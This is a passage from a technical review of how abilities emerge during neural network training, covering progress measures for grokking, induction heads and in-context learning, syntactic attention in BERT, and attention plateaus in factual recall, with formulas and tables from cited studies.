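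Ungrokking is much stronger evidence for the theory than semi-grokking, which the theory allowed but did not require, since training might instead have settled on one circuit or the other. The idea of a single critical dataset size is also too simple, because a semi-grokking run reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with roughly 2,000 training pairs, while ungrokking runs ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits that training finds from different starting points. They acknowledge that other researchers have seen grokking without any weight decay, which their account can't explain unless something else in training favours efficient circuits. They also assume, without explaining why, that the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

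### Measures that need the finished answer

Restricted and excluded loss have an obvious weakness as early warnings. Nanda and colleagues had to finish training the network, decode it and read off its five frequencies before they could calculate either measure for earlier epochs. Nor could they have reused those frequencies on the next run:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
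| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Of the four other runs, two shared no frequency with the first and two shared one each. A restricted loss based on the first run's frequencies would have missed most or all of the circuit in the others.

One can solve this part of the problem by calculating the excluded loss for each frequency in turn and taking the highest, since there are only 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues mention this variant in a footnote and report broadly similar curves. Varma and colleagues likewise measured the strength of the rotation circuit by summing its contribution at all 56 frequencies. With measures like these, a researcher who has decoded one network could follow the next one while it trains, and would need to decode a finished network only once for each task and algorithm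 instead of once for each run.

Even so, knowing that a circuit is growing doesn't tell us when the score will jump. In one run that Varma and colleagues chose at random, the rotation circuit's contribution to the right answer overtook the memorising circuit's by step 1,500. Test loss started to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. That lead of 2,000 steps comes from a single run, and nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a warning. The measure also tends to overestimate the rotation circuit when both circuits are present, because both raise the logit of the right answer on training pairs. Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory of how far a progress measure must go before the jump occurs, so they can't predict when it will happen.

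The objection applies only partly to sparse parity. Barak and colleagues worked out from the task itself which weights training would amplify, so they did not need to decode a finished network. But they could do this only because they had defined the task and knew its solution. Nobody has a mathematical definition of most tasks that language models can do.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) raises a different objection, that the two measures describe training only at a high level and do not explain the underlying optimisation. This is fair, but an indicator that tracks the right mechanism can give warning without explaining everything.

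### Other ways to do the same sums

An indicator tracks the right mechanism in a new network only if that network learns the same one. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and found variants of the rotation method in every one that generalised, including those with two layers or other moduli. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the rotation method, which adds two angles, the "Clock", and reports a second method, the "Pizza". In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The line from the centre through this midpoint has an angle equal to half the sum of the two numbers' angles, give or take half a turn, and doubling it gives the answer. The midpoint carries little information when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for those pairs.

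Small differences in a network's width and the strength of its attention determined whether it learned the Clock or the Pizza, with a sharp switch between the two. Networks often contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once. A measure that detects the Clock's products of sines and cosines inside the network could miss a Pizza circuit completely. Restricted loss would probably work better, because it is calculated only from the outputs, and both methods produce logits that peak when c equals a + b.

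*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that the Clock and Pizza methods, despite their differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a whole number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. In a Pizza network that appears to work modulo 59, one group of neurons had frequency 15, so its response repeated about every 3.93 numbers (59/15). A neuron in this group that responded strongly to one number also did so to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Such a group narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and several groups with different spacings leave only one. The Clock network had the same pattern.

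If this is right, a progress measure should transfer better between networks when it tracks the abstract method they share instead of particular components. But researchers must first recognise that shared method, which took them about two years even for addition.

A measure can also fail to detect an ability in networks that do use the familiar method. Nanda and colleagues tracked how concentrated the network's stored numbers were on a few frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for complete concentration. The coefficient rose steeply during cleanup. One-layer networks trained with weight decay and various amounts of data ended between 0.62 and 0.80. Networks trained instead with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, ended between only 0.19 and 0.26, yet they answered at least about 99.6 per cent of the test pairs correctly.

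### From a few thousand sums to the training of language models

The grokking experiments differ from language model pretraining in ways that affect whether their indicators transfer. The addition network saw the same 3,830 pairs at every step for 40,000 epochs. Language models mostly see new text, so they have much less to gain from memorising individual examples. Even for addition, grokking depended on the amount of data. Networks trained on 30 to 50 per cent of all pairs grokked, those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised immediately, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

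Sudden improvement does not depend on repeated data, however. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer to add random five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step. Training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking, but the loss on each of the answer's six tokens still dropped abruptly, at different times. The model had no store of memorised answers to clear away, so excluded loss, which separates memorised answers from calculated ones, would have little to measure, although researchers could still look for a growing circuit. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* and other recent work report grokking-like signals in pretraining, but similar curves don't establish that memorising and generalising circuits are competing there.

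Language models also need many circuits at once, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect these circuits to vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Their explanation of the sharp change in grokking requires an inefficient way of memorising that is learned quickly and an efficient way of generalising that is learned slowly, with nothing in between. If a language model has a series of intermediate methods for a task, its performance might improve smoothly as it moves from one to the next.

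More recent work supports using grokking as a demonstration, but gives little reason to expect its measures to carry over unchanged. *Beyond Progress Measures* notes that grokking also occurs in networks other than transformers, but that researchers have observed it in only a limited number of classification tasks. Barez and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, stress that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may not hold at another. The components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, and the directions a network uses to represent information drift during training. This is a serious problem for retrospective measures, which could miss an early version of the ability that uses other components. Nanda and colleagues largely avoided the problem because the frequencies in restricted loss come from the numbers being added and keep the same meaning at every checkpoint.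 Few tasks in natural language have features that stay fixed in this way.

Nanda and colleagues discuss alternatives to fully decoding a model. One is to find measures that do not depend on the task and test them on small, well-understood networks. Another, which they consider relatively plausible, is to understand small models fully and larger ones only in part, using the small models to decide what to measure in the large ones. They tried one suitable task, training a small transformer with two layers of attention heads to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. The model grokked when trained on a fixed set of 512 examples. When every example was new, training and test loss fell together in one abrupt drop as induction heads formed.

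## What changes inside a language model when in-context learning begins?

Within a short stretch of steps early in pretraining, a language model forms induction heads and becomes much better at continuing text that repeats something from earlier in the passage. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on repeated random tokens went through the same change. Researchers disagree about how much else begins at that point. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might carry out most of a model's in-context learning. Later experiments support this for copying, but much less for learning a new task from examples in the prompt.

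Researchers disagree partly because they define "in-context learning" differently. Some use the term for any improvement in prediction as a model reads further into a text. Others, including Elhady and colleagues, use it only for learning a task from examples in the prompt, also called few-shot learning.

### How a model completes A B C A B

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position.

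In the induction circuit, the keys depend on the marks that a previous-token head has added in an earlier layer:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | after A | after B | after C | after A |

At position 5, the induction head's query matches only the key at position 3, so the head promotes C. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do it, because its key at position 3 contains no information about the token at position 2.

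The circuit can form in at least one other way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head retrieves the position of the first B, and the induction head then attends to the next position. An indicator based only on previous-token heads could miss this version.

### A score for the heads and a score for the model

The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends to the right place. A researcher gives the model a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

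prefix-matching score = (1/s) · Σ (attention from position s + i to position i + 1), for i from 1 to s

A head that puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. The test uses random tokens so that the head can't rely on familiar phrases. Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, since a head could attend to the right token without copying it.

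The in-context learning score describes the whole model:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

One measure of in-context learning is a model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The result is negative if later tokens are easier to predict, though researchers usually report only its size. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

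### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed one training run for each of 34 transformers. Some had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward blocks (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately). The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short window of training and then stayed there. High prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, which came at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion for the small models. For the large models, that was perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, and their in-context learning scores never rose much.

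The pretraining loss also fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in its curve. Few abilities affect enough tokens to visibly change the average loss, but copying does. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" after its first appearance. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

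### Which evidence is causal?

The shared timing recurs across models, but it is still a correlation. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for the large models, so events at different points in training could look simultaneous. They also suggest a possible common cause. If a model first learns to combine heads in different layers at this point, other circuits that need such combinations could form at the same time and account for some of the improvement.

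They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head learns a number α that mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

new key at position j = σ(α) · (key at j) + (1 − σ(α)) · (key at j − 1)

Here σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key for C can now contain information about B without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it sooner than ordinary two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues mention the same effect in larger models but present results only for these two depths. The experiment shows that the architectural change caused the shift in timing. It is less conclusive about the role of induction heads, because smeared keys would help any mechanism that needs information about the preceding token.

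Removing heads is a more direct test. In small attention-only models, which have no feed-forward blocks, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker in small models with feed-forward blocks, where a head's effect also depends on what later blocks do with its output. The team did not run the test on its large models. Removing most of the other heads in the small attention-only models increased the score, probably because damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that copying can help predict, which means the score can rise as the model gets worse.

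Other researchers have since removed induction heads from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing all of them reduced performance on artificial sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while removing as many random heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest induction head from small open models clearly impaired copying in some of them but barely affected it in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

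That study also shows that the prefix-matching score provides little information about finished models. The best head in each of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, and these scores had no statistically significant correlation with the models' gains from context.

### Many heads and three parts

Removing one attention head can have little effect because others do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks on a small artificial task. Each input showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then another example of one of the two characters for the network to label. For a while the network chose between the two labels at random. Then its loss dropped abruptly and its accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

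Several attention heads in the second layer became induction heads. The network scored about 98 per cent both without the strongest one and with only that one switched on. The heads' contributions added up, so the weaker heads together could replace the strongest. Any second-layer head could learn the task when trained without the others, but the loss dropped later. The extra heads apparently sped up learning but weren't necessary for the final result.

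This redundancy doesn't explain why the loss dropped suddenly, since even a network with a single second-layer head showed the drop. To find the cause, Singh and colleagues supplied parts of the circuit ready-made from the first step and let the network learn the rest. They call this clamping:

| Part supplied from the start | Loss while the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
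| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token step and matching | Smooth decline |

They conclude that three parts must work together: marking each position with the previous token, matching the query to that mark, and copying the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

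A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why the parts hold one another back. Suppose that a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts, and that the network works when their product is 1:

loss = ½ · (1 − abc)²

push on a = bc · (1 − abc)

The push on a is about 0.01 if all three start at 0.1, but 0.9, or 90 times as strong, if b and c are already 1. Improving one part barely lowers the loss while the other two are weak, so the loss stays nearly flat until all three have grown enough to reinforce one another.

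The smooth declines in the table come from networks that were given the other parts from the start. In an ordinary run, each part's growth is limited by the others, so a researcher can't simply watch for these curves. The second row also matters for anyone who treats previous-token attention as a precursor. The abrupt drop remained even when the network attended perfectly to the previous token from the first step, because it still had to learn everything else.

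Clamping also explained some changes in when the drop happened. Adding more kinds of character or more possible labels delayed it, because the network took longer to learn matching in the first case and copying in the second.

### Predicting when the heads form

The timing in language models depends heavily on how much text the model sees at each step. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained transformers with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each training step, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They dated the heads by when the model's best prefix-matching score began to climb, and fitted the formula

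steps until induction heads form ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of training steps before the heads form by about 23 per cent, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35 per cent. But each step then uses twice as many tokens, so the model trains on about 55 per cent more text in the first case and 30 per cent more in the second.

Adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve its predictions, and the formula also fitted existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, it predicts the transition at about step 390. It is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which used sequences of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step. The formula predicts their transition at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues observed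 it at 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the transition.

If model size makes little difference, induction heads can't by themselves explain why large finished models have abilities that small ones lack. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to continue repeated sequences earlier on average, but they measured when models produced the correct answer, whereas Aoyama and colleagues measured when the attention behind it appeared. Even within one model, accuracy at continuing random sequences rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. The average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as that score, so part of the short delay comes from marking each answer only as right or wrong.

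A longer context can make induction heads form later rather than sooner. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task and found that the training time needed for the heads to form grew with the square of the context length. In ordinary text, a longer passage gives the model more tokens per step and more repetition to learn from. It also contains more tokens the model could wrongly attend to, and in an artificial task this drawback can outweigh the benefits.

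### How much repetition is enough?

Whether the heads form at all depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues described repetition with two quantities. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A which had some other token B after it. Reliability, P_B, is how often B follows again. They generated text with 60 combinations of the two, trained a two-layer model on each, and fitted a boundary:

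P_B = 0.156 · P_A^(−0.378)

Above this line, the fitted model predicts a best prefix-matching score of more than one half:

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency for the formation of induction heads. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads. In the second, a head that copies B every time A recurs would be wrong nine times out of ten, so it would help little with prediction.

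Repetition alone was not enough for induction heads to form, however. Aoyama and colleagues also generated text in which, apart from the repetition, each token was independent of the one before. No head reached a high prefix-matching score, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. The boundary was found using sequences of only 64 tokens and a billion tokens of training, so some models below it might have formed induction heads later.

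### Copying words and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues had another reason to think that induction heads do more than copy. In their largest model, they found a head that met their definition on random tokens and also helped to translate between English, French and German. Before the model wrote a word, the head attended to the matching word in the earlier language. Another such head matched lines by category. On a line with a month followed by an animal, for example, it attended to earlier lines with the same pattern. These examples don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

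In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this work to a partly separate set of attention heads. They used activation patching on four models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token induction heads raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence. When the next word had several tokens, concept induction heads raised the probability of its second token before the model had written the first. The concept heads attended mainly to the end of the word, where models tend to store its meaning.

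Disabling the concept heads in Llama 2 impaired translation and the recall of synonyms, but not literal copying. With the token heads disabled instead, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still copy English words. When asked to repeat a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence. The results for Pythia were less clear. In OLMo 2, an openly published model with training checkpoints, some of the strongest concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training. This pattern was also less clear in Pythia.

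### Few-shot learning and function vector heads

Suppose a prompt contains "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:". The model can't copy the answer, Cairo, because it isn't in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads whose combined output represents the task, here naming a country's capital. Adding that output while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it perform the task. Some, but not all, of these function vector heads are also induction heads.

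To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the example answers in new prompts to obscure the task, and replace the head's output on those prompts with the average. The head's function vector score is how much this replacement raises the probability of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. When they removed induction heads but spared the strongest function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as after removing random heads. The in-context learning score, by contrast,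 depended more on induction heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this difference shrank as models got larger.

Earlier studies found that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy. Most of that drop probably came from removing induction heads that also act as function vector heads, since function vector heads typically rank in the top tenth of all heads for prefix matching.

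Experiments on finished models can't show whether induction heads were needed earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints per model in Pythia and saw induction heads appear near step 1,000 and function vector heads near step 16,000. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their new role developed, and no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, long before the function vector heads did, so something else must have produced the early gains. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads.

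### What the in-context learning score measures

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether few-shot learning needs the induction transition by taking away most of the pressure to learn copying. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the passage. This excluded 31.7 per cent of all tokens. Then they tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers a model has to produce for itself, such as translating a word:

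| Test | Accuracy with ordinary training (%) | Accuracy without loss on repeated pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Few-shot tasks, end of training | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The second model learned the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the first, even though it never went through the usual abrupt transition. A control model that ignored an equal number of random tokens copied almost as well as the ordinary one, so reduced training signal alone can't explain the difference in copying. The last row suggests that part of the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy came from copying answers from the examples.

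This is evidence against the idea that strong induction heads must form before few-shot learning can begin. It doesn't show that few-shot learning is possible without any induction heads, because the second model still formed some weaker ones. Accuracy was also low in both models, and the main comparison used only one seed.

The in-context learning score improved suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse during training in the other, even as the other model learned the few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only at positions that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement either.

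The usual score is therefore a good sign that a model has begun to copy repeated text, but a poor indicator of few-shot learning. It also misses differences between models that arise early in a text, because it compares only the 50th token with the 500th. Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same score for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, because the large model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens.

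## Do grammar, factual recall and copying have internal precursors too?

Grammar and factual recall both have internal precursors. In experiments on each, attention shifted to the relevant words before test scores rose. For copying, the shift in attention and the ability appeared between the same two checkpoints, so nobody can tell which came first. In all three cases, researchers also altered the attention to test whether it affected performance.

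### Attention between grammatically linked words

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a transformer from Google that predicts randomly hidden words from the words on both sides. They trained it from scratch with three seeds and tracked both its attention and its grasp of grammar.

Their attention score relies on dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "builds". For each attention head and each word, the researchers found the other word with the strongest attention to or from it, and treated that word as the head's guess at the parent. Heads tend to specialise in one kind of link, such as adjective to noun, so the researchers used only the best head for each kind:

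attachment score = number of parents guessed correctly / number of words with a parent

They measured grammar using BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

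In every run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off, while the jump in grammar came later in the same fall. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the two scores with continuous versions. The lead time was therefore at most about 10,000 steps. They dated each jump by finding where the slope of the curve f increased most:

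onset = the step t with the largest value of [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This formula needs a measurement from after the onset, so it can date a jump only in hindsight.

### Suppressing and encouraging the links

To test whether this attention caused the improvement in grammar, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum, over all linked pairs of words, of the strongest attention between them)

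A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Attention between linked words | Loss on hidden words | Grammar accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither jump was clearly visible and grammar accuracy ended 7 points lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. I think that claim is too strong for the average score, because the model still reached 67 per cent, well above chance, and they acknowledge that it finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty also discourages attention between grammatically linked words for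 any purpose, so it may have affected something closely related to syntax.

Encouraging the attention improved the loss early in training but left it much worse later, with no gain in grammar. Across 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, attachment scores did not correlate with grammar accuracy. A higher attachment score is therefore not a sign of better grammar, though the jump in attention does help to date the jump in grammar within a run.

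Surprisingly, when the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the jump in attention came sooner and was larger. Performance also improved, although this advantage faded with longer training. Around step 6,000, models still under the penalty began to improve by another method, which probably relied on more distant words. Lifting the penalty during that change produced the worst models, and lifting it later meant the usual jump in attention never came.

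### Subject and verb in Pythia

Unlike BERT, most current language models predict only the next token. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses syntactic attention and induction heads together to mark one early transition in pretraining. If both kinds of head form in the same short period, the appearance of either is a less specific sign of the ability it supports.

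*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* also found that attention between grammatically related words increased in small next-token models, mostly in a few heads. But it compared attention at step 100 with attention after accuracy had reached 80 per cent on phrases missing from the training text, so it does not show whether attention or accuracy changed first.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed a single grammatical rule in more detail. Given "The key to the cabinet", a model should prefer "is" to "are", and given "The keys to the cabinet", the reverse. Let G be the average of log(p(is)/p(are)) on the singular sentences. The researchers then changed the values of some components of the network and measured G again:

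necessity = (G − G after replacing the values with their average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after copying in the values from the plural sentence) / (G − G on the plural sentence)

Suppose G is 3 on singular sentences and −3 on plural ones. If averaging a head's values lowers G from 3 to 0.6, the head is 80 per cent necessary. If copying in its values from plural sentences lowers G from 3 to −1.5, the head is 75 per cent sufficient.

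At step 512, the Pythia models preferred singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000, the ten runs with 410 million parameters had a median accuracy of 96.9 per cent. Accuracy changed little after that, but the circuit kept changing. In the model with a billion parameters, two heads carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb early in training, and a third head did so later. At the subject's position, 50 per cent necessity and sufficiency needed 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, and the count was small again by the end of training.

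This is an example of the problem with retrospective measures. Someone who identified the important head in the finished model and traced it back to step 2,000 would have been watching the wrong head while the model learned the rule. Tracing the neurons would have worked better, since 18 of the 21 at step 18,000 were also in the final set.

### Facts about invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on biographies of invented people, usually 64,000 of them. Each person had a unique name and six facts: a date and place of birth, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a city of residence. Each kind of fact had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 of these in training and kept five for testing, so a model could not pass the test by memorising whole sentences.

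They measured the loss on the words that state the facts. A model that has learned which degree subjects exist, but not who studied what, can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all 100 subjects, which gives a loss of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For the 500 employers, the baseline is about 6.2 nats. A loss below the baseline requires some knowledge of individual people.

The loss fell quickly to the baseline, stayed there for a long time, and then fell again as the model began to recall facts. Because the loss is continuous, scoring answers as right or wrong can't explain the plateau.

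Earlier research on larger models suggests that such recall happens in three stages. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token, feed-forward layers retrieve facts about that person, and a late attention layer moves the required fact to the position where the model must write it. Zucchet and colleagues found that the first stage formed within a few hundred training steps. Attention from the answer position back to the name rose throughout the plateau, before recall improved. They describe this analysis as purely correlational.

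In a causal test, a new model was trained from the same starting weights as an earlier run, but was forced to use the attention patterns from one of that run's checkpoints. Patterns from later in the earlier run's plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after that plateau removed the new model's plateau. The new model still had to learn the facts, so good attention patterns were enough to remove the delay but not to produce recall.

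Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, however, were worse than those of an untrained network. At those steps, the model attended to phrases such as "holds a degree in", which help to predict the kind of answer, and paid less attention to the name. Anyone using attention to the name as an indicator would therefore have seen it drop before it rose.

Zucchet and colleagues also saw the three phases in a recurrent network, which has no attention heads. An indicator based on attention heads would miss the preparation for recall there, even if the loss curve looked the same.

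### More people, longer plateau

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One possible reason is that a model has to read several biographies of the same person before it can discover that the facts go with the name. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models with ready-made attention had not read any biographies beforehand either, yet they had no plateau.

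Some people appear far more often than others in real text. When the researchers made the frequencies unequal, the plateau became shorter, but the model learned more slowly about the rarest people. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards combined the benefits of unequal and equal frequencies, and reached 94.9 per cent accuracy with 128,000 people. A model trained throughout on only 83,000 of them reached 97.7 per cent on that group, equivalent to 63.3 per cent of all 128,000.

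The number of people and how often each appears therefore help determine when recall begins, so a lead time measured on one mixture of text may not apply to another.

### Why learning where to look takes so long

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed the delay in a simplified model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each made of d numbers, and the right answer depends only on the last one. At first, the model gives every vector an equal share of attention, 1/T. Let w measure how well it has learned to turn the last vector into the answer, and let a measure how strongly its attention favours that vector. Both start at zero, and early in training:

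growth of w ≈ (1 + a) / (√d · T)

growth of a ≈ w / (√d · T)

At first, only w grows. Attention then begins to improve because w is no longer zero, and better attention speeds up the growth of w. The loss stays almost flat until this feedback becomes strong. In simulations, the length of this plateau was roughly proportional to √d · T, so doubling the sequence length T roughly doubled it. Repeating the relevant vector B times shortened the plateau by a factor of about B.

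The researchers also trained ordinary transformers to recall a value paired with a given key earlier in the sequence, a task an induction head can solve. Doubling the number of pairs made the wait almost five times as long. They suspect the effect was so large because two attention layers had to learn their patterns together.

In the simplified model, the weights that transform the input improve before attention does, but in the biographies, attention formed before the feed-forward layers stored the facts. The order probably differs because one transformation serves every input in the simplified model, while each person in the biographies needs separate facts. Zucchet and colleagues caution that other parts of a transformer can also learn abruptly, and that it is unclear how many of the jumps seen in large models come from attention.

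A more direct test is to bias attention during training. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16. The share of attention on the right positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, starting while the loss was still almost flat. Multiplying the attention at those positions by ten shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. The network also learned much faster when it started with fully trained attention, but starting with fully trained feed-forward weights did not help.

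### Later attention in earlier Pythia checkpoints

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues instead used the pattern from a later checkpoint of the same model. Across their 50 Pythia runs, they studied four tasks with one prompt each. The model had to copy the end of a repeated string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or identify an indirect object, such as Mary in a sentence where John gives her something.

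For each run, they compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the checkpoint just before it, using the same prompt. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention weights with those from the later checkpoint, but didn't change the information that the head could copy. They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the right answer rose. They excluded heads whose attention to the first token had increased from every position, a common change with no clear connection to the task.

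Patching up to 16 of the top heads together brought out the ability in the earlier checkpoint and recovered most of the difference in probability. Patching more heads had a stronger effect. In the copying task, one of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

The earlier checkpoint could thus already use the information once its attention went to the right place. But the checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, so the patch brought the ability forward by at most 1,000 steps. The patch also supplied much of the solution. For example, in the indirect-object task, one head had moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary" between the two checkpoints, so copying the later attention pattern into the earlier model points it to the answer. I would not conclude that the earlier model could already identify indirect objects in general.

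### One row at a time

Baherwani and colleagues studied attention by training a one-layer transformer on a "linear map", a task whose correct attention pattern is known. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three input bits (a sparse parity problem). A fixed table, with one row per output bit, marks which inputs matter, so learning the task mostly means learning which inputs to attend to for each output.

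The loss fell in steps, and each step corresponded to one row. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders. The researchers also tracked attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

entropy = −Σ s · log s

Here s is the share of attention on each input. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 16 inputs, its entropy for that output is log 16, or 2.77 nats. If it attends equally to only three, the entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats. In the example they examined closely, two heads together learned the row for one output bit. The entropy of both heads dropped between steps 2,500 and 3,000, as the loss on that bit fell to zero.

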